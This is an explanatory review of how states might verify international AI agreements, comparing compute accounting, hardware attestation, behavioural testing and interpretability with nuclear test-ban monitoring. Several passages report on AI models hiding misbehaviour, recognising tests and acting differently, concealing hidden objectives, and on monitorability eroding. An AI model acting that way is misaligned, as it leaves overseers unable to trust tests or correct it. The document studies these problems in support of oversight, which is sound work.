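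Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Much of the argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Seeing no serious misbehaviour in tests and monitoring is good evidence that there is none if a model can't hide bad behaviour well, but much weaker evidence if it can. The report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

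In October, three METR researchers assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

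The reviewers thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of its argument. Their own reason for accepting it will weaken as models improve. It also depends on judging what a model can't do, which METR had struggled to establish by testing Mythos 5 in June.

METR (2025) had raised a similar doubt a year earlier in its review of a pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't make obvious.

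The October reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Reviewers have since gained more access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff were receiving nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

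More access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data for a separate question, whether AI was dangerously speeding up AI research. METR again found catastrophic risk low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as other governments had to trust the United States about any unpublished intelligence on Lop Nur.

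### What access each method needs

Without a copy of the weights, a verifier can still learn a good deal about a model by testing its behaviour, but interpretability methods require either the weights or close cooperation from whoever has them.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The model's answers, preferably with its written reasoning visible and safeguards off |
| Elicitation by further training | The weights, or a developer who runs the training for the tester |
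| Probes | Activations, and labelled examples of the property |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations from a very large amount of text, and computing power to train the autoencoder |
| Steering | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
| Searching training data | The training data, but not the weights |

A developer could record the activations and give them to the verifier, but the verifier would then have to trust the recording. Sharing the weights would avoid this but create a worse problem, because whoever receives them can copy and use the model.

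Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing for the evaluation and running only code that both sides have approved. The tester wouldn't see the weights, and the developer wouldn't see the tester's private data. A tester may not want to reveal questions that it plans to use again. As with attestation, existing chips might not withstand an attack by a determined state. The verifier would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use.

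### Is interpretability ready for use between states?

One argument for using interpretability is that if a model recognises most behavioural tests, running more of them may add little, whereas internal signals can at least show when the model recognises a test. Apollo Research argues for giving evaluators deeper access to models' internals. Another argument is that a method can be useful without being reliable enough to support an accusation. Verifiers could use a suspicious feature to decide which behaviour to test next, just as inspectors use aftershocks to decide where to search.

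Sceptics doubt that anyone yet knows how much a suspicious or reassuring result shows about a model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers outside evaluators valuable but worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on existing benchmarks only because training taught it to. Some interpretability researchers have also been disappointed. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and moved some of its effort to other work.

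The methods could also become less reliable as AI changes. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed research on five sources of evidence about AI systems, including behaviour, written reasoning and internal activations. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers took effective action. Seven months later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

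On present evidence, the sceptics are right that interpretability cannot provide assurance between states. Seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of hundreds of known explosions and many thousands of earthquakes, and they still couldn't settle what happened near Lop Nur in 2020. Interpretability researchers have a few dozen models with planted problems and no agreed error rates for the most capable systems. A government accused because of a feature labelled "deception" could reasonably dispute the label, and failing to find such a feature would prove little. The supporters' more modest proposal, to use internal signals to guide further testing, needs much less certainty and could begin wherever a developer is willing to give access.

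## What combinations of AI checks have been proposed?

Compute records can't show whether a model is dangerous, and testers can't examine a model that nobody has told them about. Researchers have therefore proposed combining the technical checks with one another and with older methods such as inspections, interviews and espionage. These schemes are still proposals, though engineers are trying out parts of them.

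### Four questions for the verifier

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the US research organisation RAND, proposed one of the fullest schemes in July 2025. They designed it for rules on large-scale AI, defined as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Such rules could cap training compute, require tests of new models for dangerous abilities, or limit training with weapons data. They assume that the suspect may be a government determined to hide a violation, and that owners and users of large data centres must declare their chips and what they use them for.

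Starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses, they split the verifier's job into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
2. Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
3. Did any known data centre also do large-scale work that nobody declared?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or enough scattered chips to act as one?

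If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, every large-scale use of AI chips was declared and permitted. Several small violations under different questions could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for each question than for the rule as a whole.

A violator needs only one question that the verifier answers badly, just as it needs only one poorly monitored site. If hidden data centres are hard to find, more checks on declared models won't help.

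### Six layers

For this reason, Baker and colleagues define a "layer" strictly, as a set of similar methods that together answer all four questions, so a complete layer could verify compliance by itself. By that standard, the test-ban treaty's seismic network isn't a layer, because it can't show that an explosion was nuclear. The strict definition is useful because each added layer then gives the verifier another chance to answer every question, including the hardest one.

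In the layer based on power sensors, for example, the verifier would answer the first question by re-running parts of the declared training on computers it trusts, and the second by testing the declared models on the same computers. Power readings would show whether the chips did more work than the developer declared, and tracking chips from the factory to their destruction would make it hard to assemble a hidden data centre.

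| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy logs of their own work | Some features on sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network devices | Data passing between chips doesn't match the declared work | Devices and analysis still needed development |
| Power and other sensors | Physical readings or re-run samples don't match the declared work | Sensors, analysis and trusted computers still needed development |
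| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report what they know | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews of staff | Employees give something away or contradict one another | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or computer intrusions reveal it | Already in use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which holds only if no common cause disables several of them. They also list 15 supplementary methods, including financial audits, security cameras and satellite images. They don't count these as layers because none could fully answer even one of the four questions. But deceiving one of these methods might involve more people, which would leave more for the six layers to detect.

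### What people can add

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can help answer all four questions, and they don't depend on unfinished hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they can recognise a false one. Verifiers would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence those employees. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

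The main reason to expect staff to report violations is that many people work on an advanced model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. If automation reduced the group to 20, the chance would fall to about 18%. The real chances could be much lower, since colleagues may share loyalties and fears.

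Baker and colleagues suggest that as AI takes over more of the research, AI systems that work as engineers could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator would need someone to remove this behaviour, and that person might reveal the violation.

Interviews could catch employees who don't want to report anything. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

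Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. A country without strong agencies might rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, since each has reason to look. But that country would still have to judge evidence it couldn't examine, as other governments did after the US accusation about Lop Nur.

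Researchers disagree about how far an agreement could rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and point to strong precedents. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, but useful as a parallel check that states could set up quickly. No international AI agreement has tested these methods, so neither view is based on evidence about AI violations.

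### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues put technical checks at the centre of their scheme. To avoid being too optimistic, they made four assumptions that would each make verification harder: algorithms would improve fast, training would be split between distant sites, armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and future treaties might have to cover even this.

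A state that does secret computing has to show that the work obeys the rules, but it may believe that revealing the work would endanger its security.

The proposed solution is a neutral data centre that the parties build, secure and check together. While a state's chips are working, approved hardware produces a short code called a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, including models and programs. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it lets the state prove later that it hasn't swapped the data. The state then sends the data, encrypted, to the data centre. Computers there check the data against the codes and run the other side's tests, and only the results leave the centre.

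Harack and colleagues describe producing the codes either with the confidential-computing features that some chips already have or with new devices in the data centre's network. States could use both, so that a hidden flaw in the chips wouldn't by itself defeat the scheme. Either way, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and keep monitoring it.

They found, first, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, but could not verify rules on what data centres compute until the new infrastructure was in place. Second, they expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort. Third, they found that governments can make later agreements cheaper and safer by acting early, for example by tracking chips and keeping AI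 data centres away from military secrets.

### Inspections while the technology matures

States might want an agreement before the neutral data centre or the new devices are ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered most of the methods they reviewed to be years from use, but argued that greater physical access could often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can count chips, install cameras and check the cables between machines don't need reports from the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart's plan aims to locate AI chips, show that known chips aren't doing a forbidden training run, and make sure that evaluators test the right model. It assumes strong political support, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

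Akash Wasil and colleagues also made access the main distinction in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They sorted ten methods into three groups:

- **Little or no access:** remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **The suspected state's permission:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Rules about the hardware:** chips that report their location or their activity.

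A verifier could start with the first group even if the suspected state refused to cooperate, and use what it found to ask for an inspection. The test-ban treaty works similarly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes data-centre inspections as deployable now, citing a study by Barnett and colleagues that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously, although cameras could record what happens between visits. A framework for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring, but they call its highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

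Inspectors can also confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can establish what thousands of running chips are calculating. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, therefore concludes in his overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut data centres down and check them with inspectors and satellites. He adds that better technical tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

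Finding secret sites is even harder, because inspectors first need to know where to go. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for hidden data centres as a supplement, and Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on tracking chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later proposed an agreement that such methods might have to support. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to current AI systems. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust one another. Because an idea or a small experiment may need few chips, the research restrictions would be especially hard to check through compute records, and verifying them would probably depend more on people.

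### Where interpretability and the other three checks fit

None of the main schemes relies only on interpretability, behavioural testing, compute accounting and hardware attestation. Baker and colleagues' four questions show why:

| Question | Interpretability | Behavioural testing | Compute accounting | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the declared computing genuine? | no | no | yes, by re-running samples | yes, if chips log their work |
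| Do declared models obey the rules? | possibly | yes | only for limits on compute | no, but it can identify the model |
| Is there undeclared work at known sites? | no | no | yes | yes, if chips log their work |
| Are there hidden data centres? | no | no | no | only if chips can't work without reporting |

The four checks provide about two chances to answer each of the first three questions and almost none to answer the last. Researchers propose filling that gap by tracking chips, inspecting sites, and using whistleblowers or intelligence.

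Compute accounting is central to the scheme by Baker and colleagues and to the one by Scher and Thiergart. Both schemes include attestation, as does one of the two designs by Harack and colleagues, but all three groups also offer methods that don't require trusting the chip. All three include tests of finished models. Wasil and colleagues don't list such tests as a separate category because they focused on detecting unauthorised training and data centres rather than dangerous behaviour.

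None of the four schemes includes interpretability as a separate component, probably because they deal mainly with how to run a test securely on the right model and leave the choice of test to others. Baker and colleagues say they take a set of evaluations as given. Scher and Thiergart write that even if the security problems were solved, the science of evaluation is too young to establish many important properties of AI systems. Interpretability could be added later without much redesign, because a secure data centre that holds a model's weights could run interpretability tools as well as behavioural tests.

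MIRI also suggests requiring developers to present a safety case before they deploy a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use is safe. Airlines and the oil and gas industry already use safety cases. They would give evaluators specific claims to check, but a developer wouldn't submit one for a model it was hiding.

### New schemes and trials in 2026

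Most recent work develops parts of these schemes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's machines and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. The records would help a verifier check declared work. The paper does not cover hidden chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to detect and stop violations of agreements that work by controlling AI chips. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer chips.

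*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) starts from existing US restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Checking where those chips are, who has them and how they are used would give verifiers practice for a wider agreement. One option is a live video inspection, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. The paper rates this as relatively established but relatively invasive. Success with exports would be only partial evidence that such checks could work under a treaty, because the seller's government can make checks a condition of the sale, while a treaty between rivals would also have to cover chips that a country makes for itself.

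Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two companies' trials of equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network devices with re-running work on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan for Lucid's trial and publishes the results, including failures. This makes the trial stronger evidence than a demonstration that a company designs for itself. Both trials are very small compared with a data centre of 10,000 chips.

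In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of China's Tsinghua University, Dong recommends testing a model's most worrying abilities before release, then keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove facts about these records to outsiders without revealing the model's weights.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches the two countries might take together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

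### How long it would take and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues thought that states could design, build and install new devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside chips would take several years, because designers would have to add them and data centres would have to buy the chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were more cautious about the devices, and listed unsolved problems in making them, protecting them and interpreting their data. The small scale of the 2026 trials suggests that getting the devices installed within several months would take a far larger effort than anyone has yet made.

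Published cost figures cover only parts of a scheme. As a rough illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that if existing chips proved too insecure for the on-chip layer, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The number of chips is based on an estimate of NVIDIA's data-centre chip sales in 2023, and there are many more chips now. The cost of replacement also explains the interest in devices that engineers can add to existing machines. Precise monitoring might require one for every chip, and therefore millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work.

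Research budgets have been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a 2025 announcement of an expected $2 million to $10 million for verification and other uses of special hardware. They recommend building prototypes and pilots, then having expert attackers test them before mass production starts.

### Too intrusive, or unworkable?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose a company's most valuable secrets or a government's military work, slow innovation, and concentrate power. Their main proposal for limiting these risks is to check only very large uses of compute, which would exempt personal computers and small projects. They also propose open designs that both sides inspect, strict limits on what data can leave a building, and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action. They point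 to nuclear arms control as a model for inspections, since escorts from the host country accompany inspectors throughout.

These answers are reasonable, but most of the technical protections are as unfinished as the checks. Until they are ready, verifiers would have to rely more on inspections and interviews, which are available now but reveal more to outsiders.

A second objection is that verification will get harder every year as chips multiply and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues largely concede this. They doubt that any agreement could permanently stop people from reaching a given level of AI ability, and they see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences. If more time were needed, states could also limit chip production, at a high cost. This is a good defence of a temporary agreement, but it would not satisfy a critic who wants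 a permanent ban.

Engineers will find the political objection harder to answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the United States and China leaves their AI safety talks vulnerable to disputes about intentions, access, verification and security. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, most AI computing will remain unverifiable.

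Supporters hope that better verification tools would create some political will by giving governments a safer agreement to consider. But nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found no clear consensus on how much ready-to-use verification would change political decisions.

### What governments have put forward

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, lists software records, hardware attestation and whistleblower protection among the ways to check developers' claims. It notes that the EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives that involve audits and self-reporting, and says that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

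In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at competing companies, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026). In September, seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

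The administration's own proposal that month was much narrower. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes an alert system that the two countries could use to tell each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that China hadn't said by the next day whether it would accept. Such a system could prevent misunderstandings, as advance notice of large mining blasts does under the test-ban treaty, but it would rely on each government to report its own incidents.

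## Would the AI checks fail separately or together?

A developer could break an AI agreement by training a model in secret, misreporting a declared training run, building a forbidden ability into a model, or using a different model from the one that evaluators tested. Compute accounting, hardware attestation, behavioural testing and interpretability can each expose some of these violations. But they may rely on the same list of chips, the same hardware or the same permission from the developer, in which case one weakness could disable several checks.

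### Four violations, four checks

The table combines published assessments. Those of the checks on computing come from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) assesses what tests and internal evidence can show about a model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examines how outsiders can tell whether a model has changed.

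| Violation | Compute accounting | Hardware attestation | Behavioural testing | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training run | yes, at known data centres | yes, if chips log all their work | no | no |
| Misreported training run | yes, by re-running samples | yes, if chips log their work | no | no |
| Forbidden ability | no | no | yes, if the test brings it out | possibly |
| Deployed model differs from the tested one | yes, by re-running samples of its output | yes, if reports identify the weights | partly | no |

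Two checks can each reveal an undeclared or misreported run, so if one fails, the other may still catch it. A forbidden ability has one established check and another that isn't ready for use between states. Compute accounting and behavioural testing together address all four violations, but they overlap only when the deployed model differs from the tested one. For each of the other three violations, only one of the two methods applies.

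A rule against hidden objectives would be even harder to verify. Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests alone can't show that a model has no hidden objective, since a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They want internal evidence as well, but don't think interpretability is mature enough to supply it alone. Perhaps none of the four checks is adequate for such a rule.

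Some of the checks also depend on one another's results. Evaluators can find a forbidden ability only if they know that the model exists and have the right copy of it. Suppose compute records reveal the model 90% of the time, the proof of its identity holds 90% of the time, and testing finds the ability 90% of the time. If these steps are independent, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Adding a method therefore raises the chance of detection if it serves as a backup, but lowers it if it is another step that has to work. The test-ban networks have some of this problem too, since tracing xenon to a test site usually takes a seismic location. Seismic stations, however, can detect an explosion on their own.

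### An incomplete list of chips

A gap in the verifier's list of chips could defeat all four checks at once. Compute accounting works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are. Nobody will request an attestation report from an unlisted chip, and evaluators may never hear of a model that a developer trained on unlisted chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the gap. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them, and it had identified the buildings that housed 15% of the total. The paper estimates that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner. That is about a hundred times the 10,000 chips in the earlier example of a 52-day training run. A verifier working from public sources therefore could not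 claim that the list was complete, although intelligence agencies may know more, and most of the unknown owners may be doing nothing wrong.

The proposed remedy is for states to declare their existing chips when they join an agreement and for verifiers to track new ones from the factory. Tracking is easier because few companies make the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues point out that only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines needed to print them, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production. If verifiers track every new chip, they have to find the hidden older ones only once. That search is the hardest part, but *How to Catch a GPU* found that eight published proposals emphasized controlling known chips more than finding hidden ones.

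Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can work without the list. They therefore add more independence here than another technical check that starts from it.

### Access that the suspect can withhold

Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre, attach sensors or read chip logs, and evaluators need access to the model. A government could refuse all of this in one decision.

Evaluators already lack access under existing national rules. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, including laws and voluntary frameworks, with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. That access was not enough to check every safety claim in any of the seven cases they examined most closely. They propose extending today's voluntary testing arrangements to include probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, in which researchers replace some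 of a model's activations to see which ones affect its answer. They also want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence.

An agreement between rivals would be weak if it relied on voluntary access. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That wouldn't supply the missing evidence, but it would give other governments a violation to respond to. A verifier also knows immediately when it has lost access, but may not notice that its chip list is incomplete.

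States can keep their checks partly independent by monitoring from outside. The coalition plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort based on its intelligence agencies. The plan borrows a promise not to interfere with the other side's national technical means from the Cold War treaty on anti-missile defences. The test-ban treaty also contains this promise.

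### The same chip makers and keys

Attestation on NVIDIA's H100 starts from keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The manufacturer typically also decides which firmware to approve. A verifier who accepts attestation reports therefore trusts one company's designs and suppliers for a very large number of chips.

Other checks may use the same hardware. Chips could sign logs for compute accounting or report their own location. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the chip's private key the main security problem for location reports. Evaluators might also use a chip's confidential-computing features to protect the model and their test questions. If all four checks relied on chips in this way, a flaw in one widely used chip could weaken them all, even though they examine different things.

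Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 such flaws discovered during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-hardware technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but they usually can't repair the hardware after production. Rival states may also each distrust chips that the other side designed or made.

Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- The verifier could take over the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware.
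- Specialists could scan chips and compare them with disclosed designs.
- Separate monitoring devices, which both sides have examined, could watch the chips from outside.
- Evaluators could repeat their tests on separate computers with different questions.

The separate devices would do most to reduce dependence on chip makers, provided they come from other suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for equipment that reveals tampering, which it compares to the standard the IAEA applies in nuclear verification, so the devices don't have to be impossible to tamper with.

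### Is the tested model the one in use?

Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a public model name labels a service. The service includes the weights, standing instructions, filters, settings and hardware, and the company can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

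Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether an identifier that OpenAI attached to its answers could prove that a model was the same one as before. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different identifiers per name, and no identifier appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's answers. Four of the names were dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. An auditor therefore couldn't use the identifier to prove that a model was unchanged. The results don't show that the weights kept changing, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the identifier covers and a change of hardware might alter it.

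A verifier could check which model produced an answer through attestation or behavioural fingerprinting. With attestation, protected hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. This requires the company's cooperation, and the equipment and key management for doing it at commercial scale don't exist yet. A company that controlled the whole attestation system could still mislead the verifier. With behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider asks a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with earlier ones. One method told 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using only eight questions. Fingerprinting needs no cooperation and can pick up ordinary changes, but it can't prove a model's identity if the company is determined to deceive.

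Other researchers propose checking the calculations behind an answer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records intermediate results and the customer recomputes selected parts in protected hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers mathematical proofs that take milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier methods. The faster proofs detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but they don't prove that every weight is the same.

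Some of these methods would fail together. Attestation and recomputation both rely on protected hardware, so combining them gives less redundancy than it appears to. Fingerprinting doesn't use that hardware, so combining it with either method would give more.

The value of such proofs depends on who needs to be convinced. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews ways to govern AI models in use, rates attested test results as a supporting measure in domestic regulation but a main tool for a treaty. Parties to a treaty limiting AI abilities would need results that outsiders can check, and the treaty could create the shared testing authority this requires.

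### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural testing and interpretability are less independent than they seem, because evaluation awareness can affect both. If a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, the activations recorded during that test come from the same unusual behaviour. Researchers may find no sign of a harmful plan in them because the model isn't forming one at that moment.

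Interpretability remains partly independent of the other checks if it can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of openly available models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. The study covered 35 models from seven families, and the signal was usually strongest just before the middle layer.

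A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to change than to detect. When the researchers added the relevant pattern at a single layer in three models, the measured behaviour changed by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that a causal test has to intervene at several layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues in which changing a model's activations did make it behave more as it would in ordinary use. Changing activations therefore works in some experiments, but a verifier can't yet assume that it will work on an unfamiliar model.

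Researchers also need cases where they know the right answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a built-in marker that shows whether it is in an evaluation-aware state. The paper tests whether ten probes and two other types of tool can recover that state from the activations alone. This is a fairer test than asking a model what it suspects, though a state built into a model may differ from one that arose on its own.

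Evaluation awareness doesn't affect compute accounting or attestation, since chip logs and power readings don't depend on whether a model suspects a test. But neither check can reveal a forbidden ability, which is the violation that evaluation awareness makes hardest to detect, so neither can serve as a backup when tests miss one.

### How explosions differ from computations

Even a muffled nuclear explosion disturbs the rock around it, and instruments in another country may record the disturbance without the tester's permission. Copying a trained model produces no signal that a distant instrument could pick up, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for a state to show credibly that nobody has copied its data. Most evidence about a model therefore comes from the developer or from equipment on the developer's premises.

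Verifiers also need different skills in the two fields. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that inspectors must be as capable as the party they inspect when they judge an AI system's abilities, but not when they verify something physical. Norway has no nuclear weapons, yet its seismologists could examine the US claim about Lop Nur for themselves. A country without advanced AI expertise would have much more trouble checking a claim about another country's best model, even with full access.

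The definition of a violation is also less settled for AI. The test-ban treaty forbids one kind of event, and apart from disputes about the smallest experiments, its meaning has stayed the same since 1996. Proposed AI agreements start from different definitions. Among the plans that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four set strict limits on training compute, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Whatever limit states chose, better algorithms would give them a reason to lower it.

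Each change would affect several checks at once. A lower limit would require a more complete chip list, more precise accounts and tests of more models. A scheme that worked one year could therefore become inadequate the next, even if no equipment failed. Baker and colleagues recommend setting cautious limits where the danger can't be defined precisely, and reviewing them regularly.

### Can power and heat reveal a data centre?

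Supporters of AI verification can reply that large-scale computing leaves physical traces too. Harack and colleagues argue this by contrasting AI with cyber weapons. A cyber weapon might need only a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment, but even a moderately important AI system costs at least tens of millions of dollars to train, and the most powerful ones need highly visible infrastructure.

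The reply is right about large sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a data centre with 10,000 chips like NVIDIA's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four below that size, but four is too few to locate the boundary exactly. The paper concludes that satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state tried to hide a site, the paper couldn't rule out that even a much larger one would go undetected.

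Finding a data centre is only the first step. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images can show its rough scale but not what its chips are computing. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and metal smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power around the clock.

Heat and power help with detection but much less with identification, as those terms are used for nuclear tests. Data centres release no equivalent of xenon that would show what a model can do, so someone has to go inside or persuade an insider to talk.

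Satellites are still valuable because they don't share the weaknesses of the four AI checks. They work without the suspect's permission or trustworthy chips, and they can reveal sites missing from the list that compute accounting depends on.

### Shared weaknesses of the test-ban system

The test-ban networks are less independent than their different physical methods would suggest, partly because each government controls the stations on its own territory. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) concluded that the evidence about Lop Nur had probably come from American sensors, because China had allegedly blocked its own seismic data. But later that day the United States cited a recording from the IMS station in Kazakhstan, which had partly made up for the missing Chinese data.

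All four networks also depend on the same budget, so a shortage of money could delay repairs to seismometers and air samplers alike. The Brussels Times reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) that the European Union said in August 2026 it was concerned about a budget with "zero nominal growth", meaning that funding doesn't rise with prices. The EU urged states with overdue contributions to pay without further delay, and stressed that stations had to keep supplying data despite the tight budget.

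The treaty's failure to enter into force is a third shared weakness, since it rules out both inspections and formal requests for an explanation.

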